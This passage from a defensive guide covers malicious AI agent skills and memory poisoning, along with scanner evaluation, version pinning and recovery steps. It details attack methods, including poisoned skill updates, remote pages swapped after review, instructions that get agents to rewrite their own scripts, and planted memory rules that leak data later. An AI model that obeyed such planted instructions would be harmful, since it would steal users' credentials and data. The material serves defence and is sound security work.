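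File types cause a similar problem. Cisco's scanner ignored hidden files and couldn't examine some binary files. Trail of Bits submitted a strict mode that rejects files the scanner can't read, and also extended the scanner's code analysis to JavaScript and TypeScript. ClawHub closed one such gap by banning compiled Python, but its scanners have had to cover more kinds of file since it dropped its text-only rule, which Trail of Bits had praised for limiting attacks.

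According to VentureBeat, Gecko Security found that a developer's testing software may automatically run files bundled with a skill, without involving the agent, and that the major scanners didn't inspect these files as a threat. Developers can exclude skill folders from automated tests, and reviewers can reject skills that include their own test files.

Plausible explanations are harder to deal with, because the scanner often has only the skill's own account of what it does and why. A setting that sends downloads through a company server may be normal at that company and harmful everywhere else. Honest skills can also look alarming. Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files include a script that changes how another program loads its code, to work around a sandbox restriction. Cisco's language model rated the issue low based on the explanation in the skill. That rating was right,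 but a dishonest author can supply an explanation just as easily. Scanning more files doesn't solve this, and a stricter scanner would block more honest skills. Reviewers need evidence from outside the package, such as who owns a download server and whether the operator has asked for that setting.

Finally, an attacker can run a public scanner as often as they like. By the same arithmetic as for repeated injection attempts, a 10% chance of passing per revision becomes about 90% after 22 revisions, and the attacker only needs to upload the version that passes. An attacker who can read the scanner's findings should do better. An operator can make this harder by adding a check whose rules and results the attacker can't obtain. A malicious skill could still happen to pass this check, but the attacker couldn't confirm that before uploading it.

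### What scanning still does well

Trail of Bits concludes that no scanner can reliably detect malicious skills and advises organisations to curate their own collections. That is good advice for agents with access to sensitive data, but scanning is still useful because many attackers reuse their work. The 85 brand imitations that Liu, Chen and colleagues traced to one actor shared 26 identical lines, so a simple text comparison could have found the others once somebody identified one.

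VirusTotal's results on real malware support using it as such a filter. It caught nearly all the known malware-delivery skills and raised few false alarms, which makes automatic blocking practical. But the 99.3% may not hold for malware on its first day, because Guo and colleagues found many of their samples through public reports that VirusTotal's contributors could also have read. The two trading assistants on ClawHub also show how an old method can pass again once the attacker replaces the server and the program.

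An operator should block known malware automatically, send other serious findings to a person, and treat a clean result as meaning only that the scan found no known problem. A marketplace should also rescan its existing skills when a scanner improves, because the skills it accepted earlier passed a weaker test.

### How to evaluate a scanner

The test set should include malicious skills that the scanner's developer hasn't used for training or tuning. When dividing a collection into development and test sets, the tester should keep all skills from the same campaign, publisher or source in one set, because a random split can put near-identical skills in both. The test set should also include attacks that appeared after the scanner's release. The harmless skills should resemble those the operator installs, including administration tools and other powerful skills.

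The tester should break results down by attack class and report the number of skills in each class as well as the percentage caught. Useful classes are known malware, new malicious code, harmful instructions, attacks that combine code and instructions, and fraud that uses no malware. The counts matter because small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. For example, catching 73 of 80 malicious skills gives 91% recall, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 96%. Testing only ten skills in a class can reveal a serious weakness, but it can't establish that a scanner is reliable.

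Scanners that use a language model should examine each skill several times. Liu, Wang and colleagues got identical verdicts for 94.5% of their candidates across three runs, and 91.0% agreement when they reworded the classifier's prompt. If one run in five passes a malicious skill, a publisher who can request new scans may get it approved by repeating the request. The operator can prevent this by keeping the worst verdict until a person reviews it. As with the refusal tests, a skilled tester should then try to revise detected skills until they pass.

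Every result should come with a record of what the scanner did not inspect:

- files it skipped, shortened or couldn't decode
- file types and programming languages it doesn't support
- web addresses it didn't open and software it didn't download
- code it read but didn't run
- checks that failed or timed out

A scanner should report "not inspected" as a separate result, and that result should prevent automatic approval. Before buying a scanner, an operator should ask the vendor which kinds of file it inspects, and what sample and method produced any published detection rate. A tester can check the vendor's answer about file types by placing a harmless marker in each kind of file and seeing whether the scanner reports it.

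The acceptable false positive rate depends on how many flagged skills someone has to check by hand. At Sentry's rate of 23.4%, a company with 30 harmless skills would have to check only about seven, so it can use a sensitive scanner that would be impractical for a public marketplace.

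## Handling skills that change after approval

Marketplace review covers one version of a skill, but the agent acts on whatever the skill contains when the agent later reads it. Programmers call this fault "time of check to time of use". The gap between check and use may be a fraction of a second in ordinary software, but it can last for months with skills because a user approves a skill once and then keeps using it.

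A skill can change after approval in three ways. The publisher can release a new version in its repository. A web page or data file that the skill fetches from an outside server can change while the skill's own files stay the same. The skill can also contain instructions that lead the agent to rewrite the skill's files on the user's machine during a task. A control that covers one of these locations may do nothing in the other two.

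### New versions of a clean skill

A campaign from July 2026 shows how a poisoned update works. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to one GitHub account, which copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills, and published the copy under a nearly identical name. The main events were:

- 2 July: the publisher registered the look-alike name and copied Paperclip's source code.
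- 5 July: skills.sh showed the first installs. The skill files were still exact copies of the originals.
- 11 July: the publisher added a malicious installation guide in seven places. An agent that followed it would download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list that day.
- 1 August: Zenity noticed the skills, which were still trending.
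- 2 August: Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

By then the install counters for the family's individual skills on skills.sh added up to more than 1.7 million, but Zenity, which calculated the total, doesn't know the number of victims. The counters don't measure unique users, so someone who installed six of the skills would be counted six times. Several skills each showed nearly 300,000 installs. If most users installed the whole set, the total would represent roughly 300,000 installations of it and possibly far fewer people. The total also includes installs from when the skills were clean, and it doesn't show how many agents opened the malicious guide.

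The same person also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for 22 days after they turned malicious. The comparison is inexact because the Python packages contained the credential stealer, while the skills mainly contained instructions for fetching it. Still, the delay suggests that nobody was checking changes to popular skills as closely as new Python packages.

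Orca Security, a cloud security company, found that a prominent skill marketplace, which it doesn't name, was vulnerable to this kind of attack. The marketplace scanned skills when it first listed them and again only when they became popular. Orca got a harmless skill through the first scan and then changed it. New users installed the changed version while the marketplace still displayed the clean result, so even people who never updated their skills were at risk. Orca reports that its test skills ran on real users' machines but doesn't say how many.

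Anyone could also inflate a skill's install count on that marketplace. This is another reason not to treat popularity as evidence of safety, though it doesn't show that the 1.7 million was inflated.

ClawHub is less exposed because, as of November 2026, it holds back each new release until the checks pass, though a malicious update can still get through if the checks miss it. Removal also doesn't protect people who have already installed a skill. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that people who had installed the copied skills still had to delete them by hand. According to TechRadar, Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names reserved for future attacks. A check of their current contents would find nothing to flag.

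### Remote content that changes after review

In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated an attack through remote content. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill and presented it as a way to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. After a few days, the maintainers of a repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 GitHub stars accepted the skill, which made it look like an established project. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

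The skill sent the agent to an outside site for setup instructions. AIR controlled the address, which at first led to the real Stitch documentation. AIR says every scanner it tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR only the user's email address, and AIR used these messages to count about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

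Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the 26,000 figure, the corporate accounts or the firm's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time, so it had a commercial interest in reporting a large number. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, attributes the figure to AIR and doesn't independently confirm it.

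The method has better support. The Hacker News points out that the named scanners do check only the submitted package, and that others have independently demonstrated the same gap. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill file and the record of its acceptance on GitHub. He found competent work with no malicious code, and its only fault was the documentation address, which belonged to AIR instead of Google. The file was still in the repository on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

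Remote data can cause harm too, even if a skill's instructions never change. money-radar, one of the five harmful skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub, offered advice on foreign banks, brokers and crypto exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. On every use, the agent first fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server. The skill required the agent to recommend them through referral links that made money for the publisher. By editing the list, the publisher could change what every installed copy recommended.

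An alert reviewer could have caught money-radar, because the instruction to use the links was in SKILL.md and the server's domain had appeared in earlier attacks. But no reviewer could have checked the recommendations users would get a month later.

### Why daily re-scans miss changed remote content

In February 2026, OpenClaw promised daily re-scans of every active skill. These don't help when a skill's remote content changes, because the scanner checks only the package, while the agent acts on both the package and the remote content. The package keeps the same hash, so the scanner gets the same input as the day before. Its verdict can improve only if something else changes, for example if VirusTotal starts flagging the linked domain as malicious.

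A scanner that also opened the links would do better, but it would not see a change until its next visit. If it visited a page every 24 hours and the page changed at a random time, the malicious version would be online for 12 hours on average before the next visit. The server's owner can also send the scanner and the agent different pages. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic warns in its documentation that skills that fetch outside content are risky because the content can change after vetting.

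### Skills that have the agent rewrite their code

In *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied skills whose scripts are harmless when published. Disguised instructions in SKILL.md lead the agent to add malicious code to the scripts during a task, so a scan of the original code finds nothing wrong.

Because the instructions are in the package from the start, a reviewer who reads the text could catch them. The researchers also tried two prompt injection detectors, but both worked poorly. PromptArmor missed 85.8% of the malicious skills, while DataSentinel missed only 2.5% but flagged 56.0% of the harmless ones.

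The tests covered 12 kinds of harm, such as stealing keys, deleting files and slowing the computer down. The researchers used 300 real skills for the open-weight models and 50 for the others. They counted an attack as successful only if the rewritten skill produced the harmful effect when they ran it again in a sandbox. The average success rate ranged from 18.7% for Qwen3-8B to 43.7% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 19.0%. It never produced working code for three of the 12 kinds of harm, but attacks meant to slow the computer down succeeded 82% of the time. All the models predate Opus 5 and Astra.

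More capable models weren't always safer. Attacks on the larger Qwen3.6-35B succeeded 41.6% of the time, more than twice the rate for Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues suggest that models become more vulnerable as they get better at following multi-step setup instructions.

The researchers then tested two defences on Qwen3.6-35B. The prompt-based defence added rules to the system prompt, including one against changing skill files. The permission-based defence used the operating system to make the skill folder read-only and a monitor to block attempts to copy the code elsewhere.

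| Attack success rate | No defence | Prompt-based | Permission-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 harms | 41.6% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Using the processor for unauthorised work | 65.0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| Slowing the computer down | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0% |
| Hiding stolen data in a local folder | 37.0% | 32.0% | 0% |

The prompt-based defence did least against changes that resembled normal setup, while the read-only folder worked even when the model had been fooled.

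Read-only folders also rarely interfere with harmless skills. All 300 harmless skills completed their tasks with the defence in place. Without it, only one had changed its own code, to work around a faulty file path. The researchers also checked the documentation of 15,067 skills and found just 11 that required edits to their scripts folder, mostly to fill in settings such as access keys.

The 0% applies to this attack, which the researchers hadn't redesigned to get around the defence. A read-only folder doesn't stop an agent from writing a new program somewhere else.

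Filtering skill text could also help, because much of the attack's success came from text that imitated the platform's own markers. In a smaller test, leaving that text out of the attack reduced the average success rate from 31.1% to 7.8%. OpenClaw already replaces imitations of its markers in web pages, and a platform could do the same for skill files.

### Controls for operators

The order of the controls matters because an operator can compare and approve a new version only if the old one stays in place until approval.

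| Control | New version | Changed remote content | Rewritten skill files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and hash | Blocks it | No effect | Detects it at the next hash check |
| Automatic updates off | Delays it | No effect | No effect |
| Comparison of versions | Can reveal it | No effect | Can reveal it afterwards |
| New approval for changes | Blocks it until approval | No effect | Blocks it if the folder is read-only |
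| Limits on remote instructions | Can stop an update from fetching more | Blocks instructions but not data | No effect |
| Watching outbound connections | May reveal theft | May reveal theft | May reveal theft but not deletion |

Pinning keeps a skill at one approved version, but a publisher might replace the files behind the version number. The operator should also record a hash of the whole skill folder and have the platform recompute it whenever the skill loads. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that loaded skills also stay unchanged for the whole session. If the agent tries to edit one, a person must approve or reject the change, and the platform logs the decision with the hashes from before and after. An approved edit produces a new skill that must pass verification before the next session.

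A platform's own pinning may not work as advertised. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that AIR disclosed a fault in September 2026 affecting Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't verify that the files they installed matched it. Operators should therefore compute the hash from the installed files.

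The main drawback of pinning is that skills go out of date. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) found that 22 of 49 skills had drifted, for example because a documentation link no longer worked. Its automatic checker caught only 12 of the 22, so somebody still has to notice when a pinned skill stops working properly. Many users already have outdated skills without the benefits of pinning. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that 53% of adopted skills received no updates after adoption.

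Turning off automatic updates also delays security fixes, so the operator needs someone to look for urgent ones. On the marketplace that Orca tested, the update command refreshed every installed skill at once, and users couldn't pin one or see what had changed. An operator can avoid such a command by keeping approved copies in a private repository and installing only from there. This also prevents accidental replacements, since installing a skill on that marketplace silently overwrote any other skill with the same name, even one from a different source.

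A comparison of versions should cover every file. In the Paperclip copies, the malicious command was in a secondary guide that the agent opened only when it needed to install or start the tool, so a reviewer who compared only the main skill files would have missed it. The comparison should also include the agent's standing instructions, which are kept in files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills and found that changes to skills were more likely than other changes to come with edits to these files. Most revisions altered a rule or procedure, so an operator can't assume that an update only corrects the wording.

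The work involved depends on how often the skills change. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) counted 969 software engineering skills on ClawHub with only one version, while the most frequently updated skill had 72. Some skills had many versions with no real changes between them. If a comparison takes as long as the first review, a company with 30 skills that each change monthly would need another five hours a month.

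The platform should then require a new approval for each new version and tie it to the hash, so that later edits don't inherit it. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) recommends treating each update as a new submission and rechecking its origin, dependencies and permissions. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) argues that it should also be possible to trace why a skill changed. The person approving an update could then check it against that reason.

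Permission changes need the most attention. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that in at least one major agent, the optional list of tools in a skill's header removes the confirmation prompts for those tools but doesn't restrict the agent to them. An update that adds one entry to this list could therefore let the agent run commands without asking the user.

Frequent approval requests create their own risk. Chen and colleagues note that users often grant an agent full write access to avoid interruptions. An operator can instead group routine updates into a weekly review and show the approver the actual differences between versions. A harmful change that looks like an ordinary improvement may still get through.

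An approved skill can still send the agent to a page that changes after the review, so remote content needs a separate rule. Reviewers should list every address the skill uses and check who owns it. If a page contains instructions, reviewers can copy it into the skill folder and remove the link, so that the pin and the hash cover it. Any software the skill installs should come from a named package at a fixed version. The copied instructions will need occasional updates, and some skills won't work without their live pages.

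The operator can't freeze prices, weather and other live data in this way, so a skill like money-radar could still steer its users. The operator can reject skills whose publisher controls both the advice and the data behind it. A written rule also doesn't stop an agent from opening a link, so the operator needs network restrictions for that.

The last control is to watch outbound connections. Unit 42 recommends investigating any that the skill's documentation doesn't mention. This wouldn't have exposed money-radar, because SKILL.md named the server. In AIR's experiment, the visit to the documentation site would also have looked normal, although the message carrying the user's email address might not have. Monitoring requires logs and someone who knows what each skill normally contacts, and it may reveal a theft only after the data has gone. Even then, searching the logs for connections to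 the attacker's server, as Zenity advises, can help identify the machines that ran the malware.

### Testing the controls

An operator can test most of these controls with a harmless skill on a test installation:

1. Change one character in an installed file and start a new session. The platform should refuse to load the skill or alert someone.
2. Release a new version that lists an extra tool in its header. The old version should stay in use until someone approves the new one, and the approval request should show the extra tool.
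3. Install another skill with the same name from a different source. The platform should warn the user before it replaces anything.
4. Have the skill fetch a page that the operator controls, then change a nonsense word on that page. If the new word reaches the model, remote content can still change what the agent reads.
5. Ask the agent to edit the skill's script. The write should fail even if the agent agrees to make the change.

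To check whether anyone is watching the network logs, the tester can have the skill contact a second server that its documentation doesn't mention. The tests are worth repeating after every platform update, because the pinning fault that AIR found was in the platforms and would have affected even a carefully reviewed plugin.

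## Finding and removing attacks that persist

Pinning a skill doesn't protect the agent's other files. A skill's script can change the agent's memory, settings or scheduled jobs, and so can the agent itself if it has accepted an instruction from a web page. To find these attacks, an operator needs a list of every place where the agent keeps state.

### Where an agent keeps state

The table describes OpenClaw. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists its persistent files. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, examined how it stored memory in February. The entries on configuration and credentials follow OpenClaw's own threat model as of July.

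| Store | Who can write to it | When it takes effect | Check on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory (MEMORY.md) | The user, the agent and installed skills | At the start of a session, or when the agent searches its memory | No check of where an entry came from |
| Identity and instruction files (SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, AGENTS.md) | The user, the agent and skill scripts | At the start of every session | No check of who made a change |
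| Configuration, including tool policies | The user and any program with the user's file rights | When the platform applies its settings, whether or not the model reads them | File permissions only |
| Scheduled jobs | The user, the agent and skill scripts | At the set time, even if nobody is using the agent | Varies by version; the February code trusted their opening messages |
| Installed skills | The publisher, the user, and any agent or script with write access | Description at the start, instructions when a task needs them, scripts when they run | A hash check, if the operator adds one |
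| Stored credentials | The user and the platform | When a tool connects to a service | File permissions only; tokens are in plain text |

Saved conversations also belong on the list, because the platform uses them as history for later requests.

OpenClaw rates the risk of configuration tampering as medium because the attacker needs local access. That rating is reasonable for a remote attacker, but an installed skill's script already has local access, so it can write to every store in the table unless a sandbox stops it.

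Researchers disagree about when OpenClaw reads its memory. Wang and colleagues say that all the persistent files load at the start of each session. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. An operator can find out which is true of the installed version by putting a nonsense word in the memory file and repeating the test used for content wrappers.

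### How one instruction becomes permanent

Suppose a user gives the agent a document and asks a question about it. The document also contains a request to remember to invite a certain outside address to every calendar event the agent creates. The agent answers the question correctly and saves the request as if it were the user's preference. A week later, the user asks for a meeting with two colleagues, and the agent invites the outside address too.

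Nothing in the second conversation looks suspicious, because the user's request is harmless and the document is no longer in the context. The rule comes from the agent's own memory file, which the platform loads without the markers it would put around a web page. If the agent has rewritten the rule in its own words, the original phrasing is also gone. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that such a summary looks like the agent's own harmless note and no longer identifies its source.

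Researchers call this memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues identify four ways for the harmful entry to get into memory:

- The agent obeys a direct request to remember something.
- The agent follows a standing instruction to save useful information, and judges that the attacker's text qualifies.
- The platform summarises a long conversation to save space, and the attacker's text survives in the summary. Repeating a claim helps, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance.
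- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill that includes the attacker's step. OpenClaw didn't support this in the version they tested.

A memory entry can change an agent's behaviour without any urgent wording. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added a harmless writing convention to OpenClaw's memory, that documents should include an extra section on risks and assumptions. The agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks, although no user had requested the section. It never added the section when the user's instructions ruled it out, but users can only rule out behaviour they know about.

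### Web pages and skills that left something behind

MITRE's February investigation describes a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer. A web page contained an indirect prompt injection that imitated the model's control tokens. The model called a tool that could run commands, and the resulting script added instructions to the system prompts of later sessions. The attacker could then send the agent new commands from a remote server without the user visiting the page again.

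Researchers carried out this attack as a demonstration, and OpenClaw has since begun removing control tokens from web pages. That makes the same entry route harder to use, but it doesn't delete instructions that an earlier attack already saved.

MITRE also records an attack in which one click on a malicious link let a researcher change OpenClaw's configuration. An attacker could use this to turn off the user's confirmation prompts and run commands outside the sandbox. A changed setting can disable other defences while the agent's memory and skills look normal.

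Unit 42 describes early malicious ClawHub skills that posed as automatic updaters and registered a scheduled job to keep the attacker's connection open. Deleting the skill left the job running. Servers from those campaigns were still active more than three months after researchers first disclosed them, so the attackers could still have used any job left behind.

### How often memory poisoning works

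MINJA, a 2025 memory attack that needs only ordinary queries to the agent, got its entries into memory 98.2% of the time, according to Chu (2026) in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks across sessions in the literature up to April 2026. Several experiments have since tested such attacks, measuring whether the agent saves the attacker's text and whether the saved text causes harm later.

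| Study | Platform | Attack saved | Harm in a later session, once saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, long-term memory | OpenClaw | 75–100% | 80–100% |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenClaw | 73.7% | 55.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Code | 66.9% | 81.7% |
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% |
| Dash and colleagues | Hermes | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Wang and colleagues used a working OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and local files. The 12 possible harms included sending out a passport scan and refunding customers without permission. Without poisoning, the four models did something harmful in 10.0% to 36.7% of cases. The ranges in the table also cover these four models, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest figures. The researchers sent the attacks as chat messages, which a stranger can't do if the operator restricts who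 may contact the agent, so their acceptance rates are a poor guide to attacks that arrive by email.

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) hid the attack in documents. They made 360 samples from ordinary quiz questions and added to each a rule that would leak data through email, the calendar, a shared document or a form. They tested both platforms with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Plain text was the most effective format. OpenClaw saved the rule from 99.4% of text samples, compared with 54.5% of image samples.

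Many of these attacks did nothing at first. With Qwen3-Max in Claude Code, the rule leaked data in 6.4% of the original sessions and 70.0% of later ones, so testing only the original session would have missed most of the leaks.

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 cases with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. About 5% of attacks on OpenClaw both got into memory and affected a later session, compared with about 43% on Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. These figures come from multiplying the rates for the two steps within each class of attack, then averaging across classes. Hermes saves information more readily and puts its whole memory into the system prompt at the start of a session. OpenClaw's figure is lower partly because the test labelled some attacks as untrusted external data.

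Ma and colleagues found much higher rates on OpenClaw, where their attacks succeeded from start to finish in 372 of 480 trials across four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Results differ too much between the studies to give an operator one expected rate, and none of the studies tested Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The studies also provide little evidence about how long the effect lasts. Huang and colleagues gave an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash up to five harmless tasks between the poisoning and the test. Averaged over the four kinds of leak, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 77% on Claude Code and from 71% to 57% on OpenClaw. The rate was lower after five tasks than at the start for all eight combinations of platform and leak, although the researchers describe no consistent decline. The largest relative drop was for email on OpenClaw, from 36.7% to 10.0%. Five tasks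 may be one afternoon's use, and a poisoned entry in a file could last for months if nobody deletes it.

### Protecting the files

File permissions suit stores that seldom change, such as the configuration and identity files. An operator can make these files read-only for the account that runs the agent and edit them from another account. Like read-only skill folders, this protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. However, if the agent's account owns the files, a script running under that account can restore its write access.

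Memory is harder to protect because the agent is supposed to update it. Wang and colleagues instructed the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory and identity files. This cut the share of attacks that changed a file from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also cut legitimate updates by about 93%. Sonnet 4.5 still accepted 16.8% of the attacks and only 13.2% of the legitimate updates, so it wasn't distinguishing between the two. An owner who answered each request could get the useful updates back, but would be interrupted often.

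Approval of new memories works better when the platform enforces it and the owner can see the exact text and its source. An owner can easily reject "Invite this address to every meeting" if the request shows that it came from a PDF. The owner can check new memories in the weekly review of skill updates, as long as they can't influence the agent before then.

Integrity checks find changes that got past these controls. The operator can record a hash of each identity and configuration file and a list of the scheduled jobs, then regularly compare the current files and jobs with those records. The records should be on another machine or account, where an attacker can't update them to match. Memory changes too often for a hash to be useful, but a line-by-line comparison with yesterday's copy will show what is new. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) proposes monitoring the agent's state after memory updates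 and keeping checkpoints for recovery. As of July 2026, OpenClaw listed configuration integrity checks and change logs only as recommendations.

### Screening and labelling memories

Filters designed for prompt injection miss many memory attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as an explicit command, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or past experience.

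An attacker can plant a false fact that contains no instruction. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested his own company's memory system with statements such as a wrong number of playlists. The system's filter caught 83.2% of indirect injections in a separate test, but it refused none of the 360 false memories. These made up 1.2% of the stored material and reduced the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter can't detect a false statement about the user without correct information to check it against.

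Warnings in the prompt help only before the agent saves the rule. Huang and colleagues told the agent to get the user's confirmation before saving rules from outside sources, and to ask before disclosing anything because of a saved rule. In the calendar tests, the share of images and PDFs that got a rule into memory fell to between 0% and 6.7%, but plain text still succeeded 84.4% of the time on Claude Code and 66.7% on OpenClaw. When the rule was already in memory, the warning made almost no difference, and the attack succeeded 96.7% of the time on both platforms.

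Provenance labels record where each memory came from. Karunanidhi's system used them to rank memories by a weighted sum:

score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust in the source.

An untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its lead in similarity is greater than b × (difference in trust) / a, where a is the weight on similarity and b is the weight on trust. At the system's default weights, this margin was 0.175. The false memories gained 0.32 in similarity because their author had phrased them like the expected questions, so the defence had no measurable effect.

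Raising the weight on trust increased the margin to about 0.54. In a test where most untrusted memories were harmless, accuracy recovered from 31.7% to 70.0%. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the system stopped retrieving them and accuracy fell to 4.2%. An agent that learns mainly from email and web pages would lose much of its useful memory. Karunanidhi suggests giving untrusted memories a limited number of places in the results instead, but hasn't built this.

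### Remembering a claim without acting on it

ZoneClaw, a system by Ma and colleagues, avoids this loss by keeping outside claims without letting them direct the agent. It divides memory into three zones: a fixed policy written by the user, trusted working memory, and untrusted claims stored with their source. One process reads outside content and records claims but can't act on them. The processes that plan and carry out tasks can read only the first two zones. A gatekeeper moves a claim into trusted memory only if the policy and existing trusted memory support it.

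The researchers compared ZoneClaw with adapted versions of four other defences. The table shows each defence's combined results over 120 trials with Sonnet 4.6.

| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97 | 71 |
| Watcher | Monitors writes to memory | 82 | 67 |
| ClawGuard | Checks actions before they run | 72 | 66 |
| MELON | Runs the task again with the user's request masked | 97 | 67 |
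| PrivSep | Separates the agent's privileges | 60 | 67 |
| ZoneClaw | Separates trusted from untrusted memory | 0 | 114 |

Task completion was low even without a defence because half of the attacks sent the agent to a false source, which made the user's task fail. Across all four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agent completed the user's task in 458 trials.

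In a separate test, the gatekeeper accepted all three harmless facts in each of 30 trials and never accepted the attacker's rule in 30 others. A true claim with no support in trusted memory would presumably have to wait for the user to confirm it.

These are the best results for any memory defence here, but they come from the system's own designers. They also tried two attacks designed with knowledge of ZoneClaw, and neither succeeded in a total of 30 trials. That doesn't rule out a success rate of up to about 10%, and a persistent outside attacker might find a third method. The prototype also separates its processes through prompts and lists of permitted tools, without support from the operating system.

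Other proposals combine similar defences. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes admitting outside claims to trusted memory only as structured entries with little authority, which leaves less room for free-form notes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a check before risky actions, so that a memory of doubtful origin can't be used to authorise them.

Making memories expire would limit how long a missed poisoned entry can do harm. In February, MITRE found that OpenClaw stored memories without an expiry date. *Forget to Improve* (2026) is the closest test of this defence. It gave small models a limited memory and ranked entries by usefulness and origin. Poisoned entries already in memory fell to a fifth of their initial level within three rounds, while genuine ones stayed. Attackers regained some success by forging an entry's origin. A simple age limit would also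 delete old but correct facts, so it suits claims from outside sources better than the user's own preferences.

Starting a new session doesn't help if it loads the same memory. An agent that reads strangers' mail should therefore have a separate workspace, with its own memory files that the main agent never loads. The operator can delete those files after each task.

Memory defences also affect ordinary conversations. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this effect in five long conversations that contained no attacks. A language model that screened new material blocked 0.4% of messages. Another that checked memories as the agent retrieved them withheld only 2.2%, but this affected 14.9% of questions. A reviewer looked at 50 withheld memories and found a reason in the content for withholding only two. Accuracy didn't fall measurably, although the test could have missed a loss of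 a few percentage points. Using both models increased the number of tokens processed by 4.5%, so the main drawback is withheld memories rather than expense.

### Why uninstalling the skill isn't enough

Uninstalling a skill removes its folder, but not any jobs it scheduled, rules it added to AGENTS.md, false memories it saved, settings it changed or programs it installed elsewhere. It also doesn't stop an attacker from using a password they have already copied. Deleting a malicious email or closing a malicious web page doesn't undo these effects either.

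Asking the agent whether it has been compromised doesn't help either, because it would answer with the suspect memory and instruction files in its context, and it may have no record of what a script did.

### Recovery in six steps

The order matters because a running agent can overwrite evidence, and new passwords are useless if the attacker can still read them.

1. Disconnect the agent. Stop the gateway process, disable scheduled jobs on both the platform and the operating system, and take the machine off the network. Closing the chat isn't enough, because the gateway and the jobs keep running.

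2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the transcripts, network logs, job lists, configuration and whole workspace to storage that the agent can't reach. The copy will contain credentials, so it needs as much protection as the original. Use it to find the first contact with the malicious skill or content.

3. Revoke credentials from a different, clean device. Cover everything the agent's account could read, not just what the skill declared. In another of MITRE's cases, a researcher found credentials for several connected services through OpenClaw's configuration file. Deleting a key from the machine doesn't stop a thief from using a copy, so the service that issued it must cancel it. Check those services for changes too, such as new administrators, mail forwarding rules or unknown calendar guests.

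4. Inspect each store in the first table. Read the files in a plain text editor and compare them with an earlier copy, without using the agent. Look for addresses, standing rules and jobs that nobody remembers creating. Check the operating system for programs that start automatically.

5. Restore from a known clean copy. It must date from before the first contact, not just before the discovery. The copied Paperclip skills were malicious for three weeks before Zenity noticed them, so a backup from that period could already contain the damage. Reinstall approved skills from their recorded versions, and copy later memories back one at a time after reading them. If malware may have run, rebuild the whole machine. Issue new credentials only after this step. If no clean copy exists, start with an empty memory and default settings.

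6. Confirm the result over several sessions. Use dummy accounts at first, and include the kinds of task that might trigger a hidden rule, such as sending an email or creating an event. Compare the files again after each session, and wait long enough for any weekly job to run. Watch the network for connections that nobody can explain.

A few normal sessions are weak evidence that the attack is gone. In Huang and colleagues' weakest case, the saved rule took effect only 10% of the time. If runs are independent, such a rule has about a 35% chance of having no effect in ten test tasks, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A rule with an unusual trigger might never take effect in testing, so comparing the files is the stronger check.

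## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Scanners, wrappers and refusals help only when a program or a model handles the suspicious text correctly. Permissions and sandboxes restrict the agent's actions whether or not anyone has recognised an attack. An agent with no tool for sending messages can't message the user's passport scan to a stranger, even if an email deceives it completely. Read-only skill folders stopped skills from rewriting themselves for the same reason.

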